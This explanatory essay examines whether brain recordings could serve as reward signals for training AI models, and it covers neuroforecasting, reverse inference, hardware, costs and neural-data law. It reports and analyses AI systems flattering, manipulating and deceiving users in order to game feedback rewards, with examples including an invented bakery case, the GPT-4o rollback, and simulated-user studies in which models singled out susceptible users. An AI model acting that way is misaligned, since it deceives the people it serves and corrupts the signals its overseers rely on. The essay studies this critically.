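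A group's average brain response can therefore forecast a market even though one member's response barely predicts it. If the forecast weakens in proportion to reliability, one person's brain activity would explain a little over 1 per cent of the variation in the online audience's choices, compared with about 25 per cent for all 32 people.

Low agreement between people doesn't prove that they felt differently, because noise lowers agreement too. In the experiment by Webb and colleagues, the brain response to a single viewing of an item had a reliability of about 0.07, measured against the same person's other viewings. If the crowdfunding scans were equally reliable, about a third of each person's repeatable response would be shared with other people (0.024 / 0.07), and the rest would be personal. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different items and slightly different brain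 regions. The crowdfunding participants saw each project only once, so their data can't separate personal reactions from noise. To separate them, researchers would have to show each project to the same people several times.

### Does the sample matter less for brain data?

The forecast from the nucleus accumbens held up for audiences less similar to the participants, which could make it useful to a developer whose raters don't resemble the model's users. But Genevsky and colleagues changed only the audience. The brain data in each experiment came from one group, with an average age of 23.6 for the film projects and 25.3 for the videos, so the results don't show whether a group of 60-year-olds would have produced the same forecast.

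The audiences were also less varied than the word "population" suggests, because both consisted of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The most distant quarter was distant only relative to the other workers. Genevsky and colleagues asked the crowdfunding audience about ethnicity but don't list it among the variables used for matching. They list education twice, so one of those entries may be a mistake for ethnicity.

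People in less similar quarters made less similar choices, so the comparison included some real differences in preference. But a neural forecast could stay accurate across all four quarters simply because they still agreed about most of the projects. A stronger test would use audiences with opposite preferences.

None of these comparisons tested people from different cultures. The film trailer study came a little closer because it compared Dutch viewers' brain responses with American box-office results, but people in the two countries watch many of the same films. A developer would learn more by recording brain responses from people in several countries as they read the same answers, then testing whether each group's responses predict the other groups' choices.

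The subject matter may also limit how many people share a response. Genevsky told Dolan that the findings are most relevant to decisions involving emotion, and that his team had tested only two markets. If people share early feelings more than later deliberation, as Knutson's group proposes, they may respond similarly to a photograph of a puppy but very differently to advice about a divorce.

### When the average hides an objection

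A forecast can be correct and still ignore people who object. Suppose 90 people respond to a joke at +0.3 and ten find it insulting and respond at −1, for an average of +0.17. If all 100 respond to another joke at +0.15, both the average and a vote would favour the insulting joke. Genevsky and colleagues likewise forecast what most people would pick.

A developer could look for the objection by averaging the minority's responses separately. But a group of 32 people would include only about three members of a 10 per cent minority. If each member's response had a reliability of 0.024, the average of the three would have a reliability of about 0.07. Reaching 0.8 would take about 160 members of the minority, or about 1,600 people in total if the developer recruited in proportion to the population. Fewer would be enough if the minority's members agreed with one another more than the crowdfunding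 participants did.

Averaging ratings can hide minorities too, so some researchers keep each rater's labels separate. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) trained one network with a separate output for each rater. It performed as well as or better than a network trained on majority votes, and differences between its outputs helped identify items that people disagreed on. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues also predicted individual raters' labels, then let the developer choose who sits on a simulated jury. A developer worried about insults could give more seats to the people they target.

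The same methods would work less well with neural responses. If one recording had a reliability of 0.07, a separate output for each person would mostly fit noise. A wide spread of responses could also reflect differences in skulls and caps rather than opinions. By contrast, if 40 out of 100 raters choose answer B, the developer can be fairly sure that many people prefer it. The raters can also explain their choice, whereas a drop in nucleus accumbens activity doesn't reveal whether a joke was insulting or just dull.

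## What would a model learn if it were rewarded for brain responses?

If a model is rewarded partly for activity in readers' nucleus accumbens, it will learn to write answers that raise that activity, whatever the reason. A correct and useful answer might raise it, but so might a compliment. A developer therefore has to know what the signal indicates before training on it.

### What does activity in a region mean?

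In a typical fMRI experiment, researchers give people a reward and find that the striatum becomes active. A researcher makes a reverse inference when they see activity in the striatum and conclude that the person felt rewarded.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack objected to how freely neuroscientists inferred mental processes from brain activity. One team had seen activity in the striatum when people punished a cheating partner in an economic game, and inferred that punishing was rewarding. Another compared rats suckling pups with rats given cocaine, saw more activity in the striatum during suckling, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. These conclusions follow only if nothing but reward activates the striatum, and most brain regions respond to many things.

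The inference can still make a mental process more probable. If M is the process and A is the activity, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M | A) = P(A | M) · P(M) / [P(A | M) · P(M) + P(A | not M) · P(not M)]

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a region on the left side of the brain known for its role in language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that language is involved by about 2.3, a number known as the Bayes factor. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that language was involved should become 69 per cent sure after seeing the activity. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the area, 199 did not involve language.

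The regions that interest AI developers have the same problem. In *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, Cao and Reimann (2020) imagine a researcher who sees activity in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex and takes it as a sign of reward. They looked up one point in that region in Neurosynth, a database that automatically combines thousands of published studies (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011, *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data*). From a starting point of 50 per cent, activity there raises the probability that a study mentions "reward" to 70 per cent, but it raises the probability for "mentalizing" to 79 per cent and for "autobiographical memory" to 84 per cent. An answer that activates this region may therefore have pleased the reader, or it may have made her think about someone else's thoughts or recall an event from her own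 life.

The 50 per cent starting point is also arbitrary, as Cao and Reimann stress. If reward had a prior probability of 10 per cent, the same evidence would raise it to only 21 per cent.

The anterior insula is also hard to interpret. In the YouTube study, researchers took its activity as a sign that viewers expected something bad. Cao and Reimann found that other researchers had linked activity in the insula to negative feelings, social influence and even the desire for rewards. Switching to fNIRS doesn't solve this problem, as *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025) warns.

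### Does a tested decoder avoid the problem?

Some researchers think the criticism has gone too far. *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) calls the belief that all reverse inferences are invalid "overly pessimistic and unwarranted". Poldrack himself suggested ways to strengthen such inferences, such as looking for supporting evidence in behaviour or using smaller regions. In his Broca's area example, the Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

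A more ambitious reply is to replace the informal guess with a measured prediction, as Poldrack (2011) describes in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. A decoder can use the pattern of activity across many parts of the brain, which Cao and Reimann consider much more selective than the activity of one region. A decoder built on a single study may recognise only that study's task, so *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) decodes mental functions across many studies.

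A developer with a well-tested decoder could use it without a theory of how the striatum works. If the decoder's "satisfied" label matched what people said 80 per cent of the time, it would be informative whichever brain regions it used. But that accuracy holds only for the kind of answers used in the test, and training changes the kind of answers the model gives.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are helpful, and that 60 per cent of the helpful answers and 30 per cent of the unhelpful ones get a high neural score. An answer with a high score is then helpful 67 per cent of the time (0.30 / 0.45). The developer starts rewarding high scores, and the model learns to put a compliment in its unhelpful answers. Half of its answers are still helpful, but 80 per cent of the unhelpful ones now get a high score, so an answer with a high score is helpful only 43 per cent of the time (0.30 / 0.70).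 The training appears to have worked, because the share of answers with high scores has risen from 45 to 70 per cent.

In Poldrack's terms, the model has raised P(A | not M), the probability of the activity when the mental process the developer cares about is absent. Researchers can use large databases to estimate that probability for existing material, but not for what a model produces after searching for new ways to cause the activity.

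### When the pleasant answer is wrong

Even a decoder that measured pleasure perfectly could be a bad guide to quality. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether her planned bakery will make money. One answer points out that the rent exceeds her expected sales. Another praises her courage and says that passion matters more than spreadsheets. After thinking about both, she rates the correct answer 3.4 and the flattering one 3.0, but their neural scores are −0.2 and +0.8 because the correct answer was disappointing to read.

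If the developer adds λ times the neural score to the rating, the totals are 3.4 − 0.2λ and 3.0 + 0.8λ. They are equal when λ is 0.4, and above that the flattering answer has the higher total. The last column of the table uses the known best solution to the RLHF objective, with β at 0.2, and assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training.

| λ | Correct answer's total | Flattering answer's total | How often the trained model flatters |
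|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.00 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3.28 | 3.48 | 73% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.80 | 95% |

A weight below 0.4 is not safe. At 0.2, the correct answer still has the higher total, but the model gives flattering answers more than twice as often as it would without the neural score.

The numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have scanned people's brains as they read pleasing falsehoods and unwelcome truths from a chatbot, but there is related evidence. In *Valuation of Knowledge and Ignorance in Mesolimbic Reward Circuitry* (2018), Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Sharot found that the brain's reward circuitry treated a chance to learn about good outcomes as valuable, but not a chance to learn about bad ones. A wine study in Cao and Reimann's review found that a higher price increased both the pleasure people reported and activity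 in a nearby part of the prefrontal cortex. The brain signal followed the same misleading cue as the rating, so it couldn't have corrected the rating.

The theory behind neuroforecasting gives another reason for concern. If activity in the nucleus accumbens reflects an early feeling, as Knutson's group argues, it may help to forecast what a crowd will click on. But it would miss the reasons people think of later, such as the rent the woman remembers when she thinks the answer over. Those can be reasons for distrusting an answer as well as for declining an offer.

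For some outputs, such as a joke or a relaxing piece of music, a person's immediate response is close to what they wanted, and second thoughts may add little. The argument against rewarding pleasure applies mainly to answers that people will rely on.

### The same signals follow propaganda

In *Intersubject correlations in reward and mentalizing brain circuits separately predict persuasiveness*, Cohen, Leong and colleagues (2024) scanned the brains of 46 people in Chicago while they watched eight short ISIS propaganda videos. Four "heroic" videos offered personal glory, and four "social" ones focused on the oppression of Muslim communities. After the scan, 34 of them watched the videos again and rated how strongly they agreed that each one "would help the militant group recruit".

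The researchers measured how closely each person's brain activity matched everyone else's, much as Dmochowski and colleagues had done with EEG. They first predicted the ratings from the type of video, the viewer's gender and questionnaire answers, such as whether viewers could picture themselves in the scene. Adding the match in the ventral striatum improved the predictions (p = 0.030), as did adding the match in the mentalising system (p < 0.001). The match in the striatum predicted ratings only for the heroic videos, and the match in the mentalising system did so only for the social ones. The results held after the researchers removed the effects of brightness, sound level and other basic features.

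This was a success by the usual test of incremental value, but the outcome the signal helped to predict was how well a video would recruit for a terrorist group. A model rewarded for this signal could score as highly with effective propaganda as with an effective health campaign. The pooled analysis of 16 fMRI studies likewise linked the reward and mentalising systems to whether messages worked, and a message can work without being true.

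The ISIS study is weak evidence for anything more specific. The simple correlations with the ratings were 0.21 for striatum responses to heroic videos and 0.18 for mentalising-system responses to social videos, so each accounted for 3 to 4 per cent of the variance. Cohen and colleagues had not predicted this pattern and describe the analysis as exploratory. None of the participants identified as Muslim, and the researchers had no data on real recruitment. Participants rated each video's effect on other people, so they could give a high rating to one they found repellent. Because all eight videos were propaganda, the study can't show whether the signals favour false messages over true ones.

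Cohen and colleagues suggest that the same measures could be used to evaluate counter-propaganda. That is plausible, but someone would first have to decide which side's videos ought to persuade, and the brain data is irrelevant to that decision.

### What happened when users' reactions became a reward

OpenAI has already trained a widely used model on quick reactions, using clicks rather than brain responses. It released this GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI, the update tried to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

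The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tested it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes, and OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem, so the episode doesn't show what that reward would have done alone. But people have less time to think before a neural response in the first few seconds than before a click, so the neural response may be even further from their considered judgement.

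Experiments better isolate what models learn from user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on real users in which training a model to attract "love" reactions increased them by 28 per cent. The researchers had to balance this reward against others because the model found ways to exploit it.

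*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave higher approval to conversations with a greater risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic's summary, approval fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on advice from these conversations, except when they had come to believe something false. Users can therefore approve of a conversation at the time and disapprove of it later, and some never discover that they were misled.

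### What a polite rating can hide

The strongest reason to record brain responses anyway is to detect confusion or doubt that ratings miss, rather than to measure pleasure. A rater may give an explanation four stars because it sounds competent, even though she got lost halfway through. Another may feel uneasy about an answer but be unable to say why, or may not want to seem difficult. A decoder that could detect these reactions would give developers useful information missing from the ratings.

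Thorsten Zander of Zander Labs makes this case in an undated DataRoot Labs interview, *Prof. Dr. Zander on the Transformative Impact of Passive BCIs and AI*. He says that his company's passive brain-computer interfaces detect when an autonomous system confuses a pilot, so that the machine can adjust, but he gives no accuracy figures. In a deceptive advertising study included in Cao and Reimann's review, the most deceptive claims may have drawn more attention at first, but believable claims drew more of the later activity linked to reasoning about beliefs. Such signals may therefore help least with convincing falsehoods. The hallucination study by Zhu and colleagues suggests the same, since EEG worked less well on errors that readers had missed.

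Neural responses may also be harder to fake than explicit ratings. A rater who is paid per answer can click at random, but would struggle to produce a convincing error-related potential on demand. Raters can still alter the recording by thinking about something pleasant or tensing their jaws, and they would have more reason to learn such tricks if their pay depended on the recording.

Making a signal harder for raters to fake doesn't make it harder for a model to exploit, and may make it easier. A rater who recognizes a compliment as flattery can withhold a thumbs-up, but she may not be able to stop herself from enjoying it. If the reward is based on her involuntary response, she can't overrule that response.

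### Zander's claim and his warning

Zander expects much more from the technology than a check on polite ratings. In an April 2026 podcast episode, summarised in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls his company's work "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem". The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people actually value.

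In *Neuralink, Passive BCIs And The Future Of Neuroadaptive Technology*, Zander argues that AI systems pursue narrow goals because they lack a deeper understanding of human context. Systems that adapted to a person's brain activity in real time could take account of their emotional and cognitive state as well as the task. He thinks the most useful information lies in a few decisive mental processes, which condense many considerations into about one bit per second. He therefore suggests that a slow and noisy recording from outside the skull might be enough.

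Knowing how someone feels is different from knowing what they value. A man who wants to stop gambling may feel excited by a casino advertisement, and a system that adapted to his excitement would work against his goal. The Existential Hope Podcast's *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals* (2026) takes up a related question in a chapter titled "Should AI act on your first instinct?"

Zander recognises part of this difficulty. He told DataRoot Labs that detecting surprise is much more useful when the system can also identify the cause, which might be a bird outside the window. This is in effect Poldrack's problem that one response can have many causes. Zander said his company is working on tools to supply such context. Context could help a system link a reaction to the right sentence, but it wouldn't show whether the reader should have been pleased.

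He also warns that social networks could record people's brain reactions to political content and use them for "highly targeted manipulation", which might become a form of mind control. He supports strong laws but doubts they would be enough, because people may hand over their data willingly. He suggests making users aware of the risk so that they can, for instance, turn the device off when they read political news.

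Turning off a headset would protect a person's own recordings, but it wouldn't protect her from a model trained on other people's. If a developer recorded a few hundred paid volunteers and built a reward model from their responses, the resulting chatbot could use what it had learned on millions of people who had never worn a headset. The same recordings could lead to the manipulation Zander fears or the alignment he hopes for, depending on what the developer rewarded.

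### Flagging an answer instead of rewarding it

A developer could use the recordings without rewarding the model for any brain response. When the rating and the neural score disagree, the software would send the answer to a reviewer to check without seeing either score. A high rating with signs of confusion might mean that the explanation is unclear, and a neural score far above the rating might mean that the answer is flattering. In the bakery example, the score of +0.8 would lead someone to check the rent instead of helping the flattering answer win.

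A weak decoder can be good enough for this use. Suppose that raters have approved 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a fault, and that the decoder flags 60 per cent of the faulty answers and 30 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would read the 330 flagged answers and find 60 faults. If they picked answers at random, they would have to read about 600 to find as many. The decoder saves 270 reviews but needs 1,000 recordings, so it saves money only if a recording costs less than 27 per cent as much as a review.

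Flagging also limits the damage from reverse inference. If the decoder mistakes a happy memory for flattery, a flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a reward based on the same mistake may affect thousands of answers through training.

But flags can turn into a reward indirectly. If reviewers see only answers that made readers uneasy, they will correct the faults in those but not the ones in soothing answers. A model trained on the corrected labels could then learn that soothing answers are safer. To prevent this, the developer would have to flag unusually pleasant responses too and have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged answers. The developer would also have to avoid training the model to reduce the number of flags, since the easiest way to do that might be to stop telling people things they don't want to hear.

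Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. With GPT-4o, OpenAI overrode the doubts of its own expert testers.

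## Could neural ratings be collected at the scale that training needs?

No developer has published a budget for neural ratings, but a rough calculation shows how large it would be. Take 100,000 outputs, show each to 32 people in an fMRI scanner, and allow 16 seconds per trial, as in the crowdfunding experiment. The scanning alone comes to

100,000 × 32 × 16 / 3,600 ≈ 14,200 hours

One scanner running eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about seven years to collect these ratings. If the outputs were 300-word chatbot answers, each would take about 75 seconds to read, and the total would rise to about 66,700 hours. Scanning fewer people per output would save time, but one person's scan is a very weak guide to anyone else's reaction.

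### What else would the money buy?

A set of 100,000 outputs is not large by current standards. Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has about 40,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a collection of 40 million pairs, and AI models labelled most of them with some human guidance.

Labels are also cheap. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) estimated that a human preference label for a pair of summaries cost about $0.67, and an AI label $0.06. Assuming a scanner costs $600 an hour, the 14,200 hours would cost about $8.5 million, or $171 for each pair of outputs. That $171 would buy about 255 ordinary labels for the same pair, or eight specialist labels at $20 each.

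If 55 per cent of users prefer answer A, a survey of 255 of them will show a majority for A about 95 per cent of the time. If only 52 per cent prefer it, the survey will do so 74 per cent of the time. In the crowdfunding experiment, the brain activity of 32 people explained about a quarter of the variation in the online audience's choices. If scores and choices follow bell curves, a forecast that accurate would rank a random pair of items correctly 67 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the survey, but it is rough because some random pairs are easier to rank than others.

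A survey's larger size stops being an advantage when its raters differ from the users, and can make the wrong answer more likely. If 55 per cent of users prefer A but only 48 per cent of the people in the rater pool do, a majority of 255 raters will pick A 26 per cent of the time, and a majority of 2,550 raters will pick it only 2 per cent of the time.

The developer should buy more labels while the main problem is random disagreement among raters. Once extra labels stop helping, it should try raters who resemble the users, or a question closer to the one that users face. Brain scans are worth considering only if the ratings are still biased after both changes, and even then only for a small sample. Scanning people's responses to 1,000 outputs instead of 100,000 would take about 142 hours and cost $85,000.

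### Can portable EEG bring the cost down?

EEG removes the scanner charge, but raters would still have to spend hours reading. If they earn $20 an hour and spend a quarter of each session having the headset fitted, the original 14,200 hours would cost about $380,000 in wages, or $7.60 per pair. That is about the price of 11 ordinary labels. Headsets and technicians would add to the cost. Nobody has shown that 32 people's EEG can replace 32 people's fMRI scans.

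The cheapest headsets have few electrodes. Most wearable devices have one to six, compared with 19 to 25 in a typical clinical system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. With so few, it is harder to separate brain activity from blinks and muscle tension, and no nearby electrode can fill in for a faulty one.

Mikhaylov, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*, recorded 19 people at rest with three consumer headsets and then with a laboratory amplifier. At the back of the head, one headband matched the amplifier well, with no significant difference in alpha, beta or gamma power. The Muse S, a popular headband for sleep and meditation, did much worse. Seventeen of its recordings contained no recognisable EEG at the electrodes behind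 the ears, even though the Muse software showed a green light for good contact. A developer who sent these headbands to raters' homes and relied on that light could collect a large amount of unusable data.

Some portable devices can detect evoked responses, which are more relevant to rating. In *Validation of Neuphony 8-channel EEG flex cap*, Rani, Singh and Mishra (2026) tested 25 people twice, at least a week apart, once with a cap of eight dry electrodes and once with a 64-channel laboratory system. The cap picked up the P300, a response to a rare event that someone is watching for, but the size and timing of the response differed significantly between the devices. The researchers suspect that the Bluetooth connection caused a delay. Software can subtract a constant delay, but if the delay varied by a quarter of a second, a developer could attach a reader's reaction to the wrong word.

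Each person heard about 90 rare tones, and the researchers averaged the responses. A device can therefore pass this kind of test and still be too noisy to score a single answer.

Movement is another difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one for people who sit and read. In *A Soft Sponge-Pillar Electrode Platform for Motion-Tolerant Ambulatory EEG and Sleep Monitoring* (2026), the strength of alpha waves relative to noise fell only from 17.6 decibels (about 58:1) when the wearer sat to 16.5 (about 44:1) when the wearer walked. However, alpha waves are among the largest signals in EEG, and an error-related potential is far smaller. The form of the device mattered more than walking did, as the same electrodes achieved 17.6 decibels in a baseball cap but only 12.1 in a headband.

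*Traditional Machine Learning Outperforms EEGNet for Consumer-Grade EEG Emotion Recognition* is more optimistic about the hardware. Citing earlier tests of Emotiv headsets, it argues that consumer devices can match research systems in a laboratory, and that problems elsewhere come from movement, interference and poor contact. This seems to depend on the headset, since the Muse recordings failed in a controlled experiment with people sitting still. For a developer, a supervised rating room with a good cap is a safer plan than headsets in raters' homes, but it saves less money.

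### Jenga in a warehouse

Zander Labs, whose EEG hardware was designed for collecting training data, tested its electrodes against a laboratory system. In its *NAFAS' Unobtrusive Mobile EEG electrodes* (2025), 19 people wore a patch with ten sensors on each side of the face, and 20 other people wore the laboratory system's 96 electrodes. The patches recovered known brain responses in the group averages, and wearers said they were largely unaware of the patches. But the company compared different people, chose the patch electrode whose response looked most similar to the laboratory one, and gave no numerical measure of the match.

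Zander Labs' marketing piece *Bringing the lab into the real world* goes further, describing the quality as "approaching the 64-channel gold standard". Elsewhere, the company acknowledges that the patch can't fully map where signals come from because it doesn't cover the whole scalp. The company works around this by identifying noise from how signals change over time. That may be enough to detect a blink, but it can't recover information from parts of the head without electrodes.

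In 2026 Zander Labs was working with Encord, an American company that sells tools for labelling training data. Dir.bg's *Могат ли мозъчните вълни да направят роботите по-умни?* describes a trial at Encord's warehouse in San Leandro, California, where employees wore camera glasses and brain-wave sensors while they played Jenga and did other tasks. The companies say the recordings can show when someone hesitates, makes a mistake or acts with confidence, and that this information would improve robot training data.

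Dir.bg reports no results from the trial. It repeats Encord's claim that data with detailed written annotations, such as a note that the right hand is tightening a bolt, is worth up to 100 times as much for training as ordinary first-person video, at about 20 times the cost. That claim does not cover brain recordings. To show that EEG adds something, the companies would have to compare robots trained with and without it on the same video and annotations. A benefit would be hard to show with Jenga, because a camera can record a hand pausing or a tower falling.

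Other companies are trying similar approaches. According to The Robot Report, BrainCo records its operators' EEG along with their movements and presents this as a way to capture the commands the brain sends to the hands. Researchers have also published a smaller, comparable dataset, *EgoBrain*, which contains 61 hours of 32-channel EEG and first-person video from 40 people.

Collecting 14,200 hours of brain data of some kind is clearly possible. The start-up Conduit says it recorded about 10,000 hours from thousands of people in six months (Tom's Hardware, *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*). Piramidal, another start-up, trained a model on more than 4 million hours of EEG. But neither collection pairs brain responses with judgements of AI outputs. Conduit wants to turn thoughts into text, and Piramidal's seizure detector needs recordings from patients. A developer could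 use such data to pretrain a decoder, but would still need new recordings to learn how readers' brains respond to bad answers.

### Predicting the response instead of recording it

Software that predicts brain activity from content could score any number of outputs without new participants. The best-known example is *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli et al., 2025), from Meta. It feeds a film's images, sound and dialogue into existing AI models, then uses another network to predict fMRI activity from the features they extract. TRIBE won the Algonauts 2025 competition, in which entrants predicted how four people's brains had responded to films. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.21 with the scans, explaining around 5 per cent of the variance, although noise in the scans limits how high any score can be.

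The competition covered 1,000 areas of the cortex but left out the nucleus accumbens, the most useful region in the crowdfunding and video forecasts. In March 2026, Meta released a successor, TRIBE v2, trained on data from more than 700 people. Its predictions for an average person suit population forecasting better than individual ratings, because an average leaves out how readers disagree.

A prediction also differs from a recording in what it can tell a developer. Write y for an output, L for a particular reader's label and f(y) for the predicted brain response. Once y is known, f(y) is fixed, so

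P(L | y, f(y)) = P(L | y)

If an answer bores Ana and delights Ben, the predictor still gives both the same number. Adding their ages or past recordings could produce different numbers, but those would reflect information collected beforehand, not how either reacted today. A prediction therefore can't reveal the confusion behind a polite rating, and detecting that confusion was the strongest reason for recording anyone.

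The equation describes an ideal reward model that has extracted everything relevant from the text. Real reward models learn from limited data, and a predictor trained on other people's brain responses can add information they haven't learned. For example, a reward model trained on 10,000 labels may not have learned that readers get lost when a sentence nests three clauses. If the predicted response changes at such sentences, the reward model can learn the pattern from fewer labels. The self-driving agent rewarded for predicted EEG responses to road scenes may have benefited this way.

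As with the driving reward, a fair test would compare the predictor trained on scans with one trained on something cheaper to collect, such as reading difficulty or emotional tone. If the second predictor helps as much, the developer doesn't need the scans.

A model trained to raise a predicted response may also learn to exploit the predictor's errors, as the relaxing-music generator seems to have done. TRIBE was trained on the neural responses of people watching films, so chatbot answers are unlike its training data even before a model is optimized against it.

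### Eye movements that no reader made

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested this approach more directly with gaze in *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), adding simulated eye movements to a reward model. They ran each request and answer through a model that predicts how people read, such as how long a typical reader's eyes would rest on each word. A small network converted these predictions into the format the reward model uses to represent text. The researchers then either placed the converted predictions alongside the text or added them to it word by word.

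They trained reward models based on Llama 3 and Mistral with and without these features, using two public sets of human preferences. With the simulated gaze, the reward models picked the answer people had preferred significantly more often. No one's eyes were recorded for those answers, so the improvement can't have come from any rater's private reaction. The gaze predictor may have added general information about how people read, or the extra inputs and network layers may have made the reward model easier to train. Pairing each answer with the simulated gaze for a different answer would help separate these explanations.

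*OASST-ETC* (2025), from the same group, used an eye tracker to record 24 real people reading chatbot answers. Their reading patterns differed between the answers they preferred and the ones they didn't. Real gaze can therefore contain information about a person's preference, which fits the improvement that Chang and colleagues found with mouse movements and webcams. Gaze is also much cheaper to collect than EEG, so a webcam is the first baseline that neural recordings need to outperform for a developer who wants to know how a particular reader reacted.

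### Who agreed to the existing recordings?

Companies that sell headsets can get brain data more cheaply from their customers. In autumn 2026 *Science* published an investigation of how they use it. Mediafax reports that journalists spent a year examining the privacy policies of 57 companies whose devices record the brain's electrical signals. Four had no policy, and the policies of another 11 covered only visitors to their websites. *Данные мозга пользователей тайно передают нейросетям* (2026) reports that about a third of the companies didn't explain where the brain recordings went. According to Tom's Hardware, more than two-thirds allowed corporate transfers of data without users' consent. An AI company that bought a headband maker could therefore obtain its customers' recordings.

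Interaxon, which makes the Muse, confirmed that it had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings. That is more than three times the scanning time in the calculation above. Interaxon's privacy policy had not explicitly mentioned this use, and the company changed the policy after *Science* asked about it. Emotiv also updated its policy, which now requires opt-in consent for training on customers' data.

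Interaxon says it removed names, email addresses and postal addresses first. This gives limited protection because the recordings themselves can reveal personal information. Piramidal's system identified nine out of ten seizures in a pilot study, so a recording made to rate chatbots might show that a rater has epilepsy. At the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026), a researcher described a model that predicts age, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder from brain data. He also warned that someone may be able to reconstruct training data from a model, as studies have shown with language models.

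Ordinary security failures can also expose people's brain data. Tom's Hardware describes an engineer who was fixing the connection to his smart sleep mask when he found that he could read other owners' brain waves.

University researchers generally need approval from an ethics committee before recording anyone's brain activity. Mindwise's *Brain Data Leak Out* notes that many commercial devices get no independent ethical review. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that training general-purpose models on brain data raises new questions because such data used to stay within tightly governed clinical and research settings. A company that paid raters to wear headsets would move brain data further outside those settings.

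### What would the law require for paid raters?

Colorado and California passed the first American state privacy laws on neural data in 2024, and at least six more states have been moving toward similar laws, according to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*. Some of these laws protect paid raters less than they protect headset customers.

| State | What counts as neural data | Position of a paid rater |
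|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of nervous-system activity, but not inferences from other data | The law covers workers at larger businesses. They must receive notice, and can request deletion and limit some uses. |
| Colorado | Measurements of nervous-system activity that a company uses, or intends to use, for identification | The law requires consent but excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. |
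| Connecticut (since July 2026) | Measurements of central nervous-system activity | The law requires consent, with a similar exclusion. |

California's definition of neural data leaves out responses that software predicts from a text, though it would cover the recordings used to build the predictor. The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. Three senators announced plans for one, the MIND Act, in September 2025.

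The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any neural recording that the developer can link to a person, although EU law has no separate category for neural data. If the recording reveals something about health, stricter rules apply, and explicit consent is the most likely legal basis. Consent must be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer. The consent would be more likely to be valid if raters could do the same work for the same pay without a headset.

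The EU's AI Act may be a bigger obstacle. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use biometric data to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's preamble lists satisfaction as an emotion, so a decoder that labels an employed rater "satisfied" or "unsatisfied" looks close to the banned use, even if the developer only wants to judge the answer. A decoder that detects whether someone noticed an error is easier to defend, since noticing isn't obviously an emotion. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a company training a commercial chatbot couldn't rely on that exemption.

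UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and full transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity or build profiles of them. A rating company could easily end up doing both, because recordings of a rater's attention to each answer also show how attentive she is at work. To follow the recommendation, the company would have to keep the recordings away from anyone who decides on pay or dismissal.

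Many raters already work for low pay, and they could agree to sell their neural data because they need the money, a problem that consent forms don't solve. Mediafax reports that a Chinese company, MATRIX, is developing a platform where people could sell access to their sleep recordings, and that specialists fear people on low incomes will sell biological data for the same reason.

### Withdrawing after the model has learned

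Under the GDPR, a rater can withdraw consent at any time. The developer then has to stop using the recordings and, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them, delete them. Outside the EU, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv in 2023 to erase the brain data of a former senator who had bought one of its headsets.

If a participant withdraws consent, a developer can easily delete the recording, but it may already have helped train a decoder, whose scores were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train a chatbot. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. But the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so the developer can't assume that deleting the recording ends its duties.

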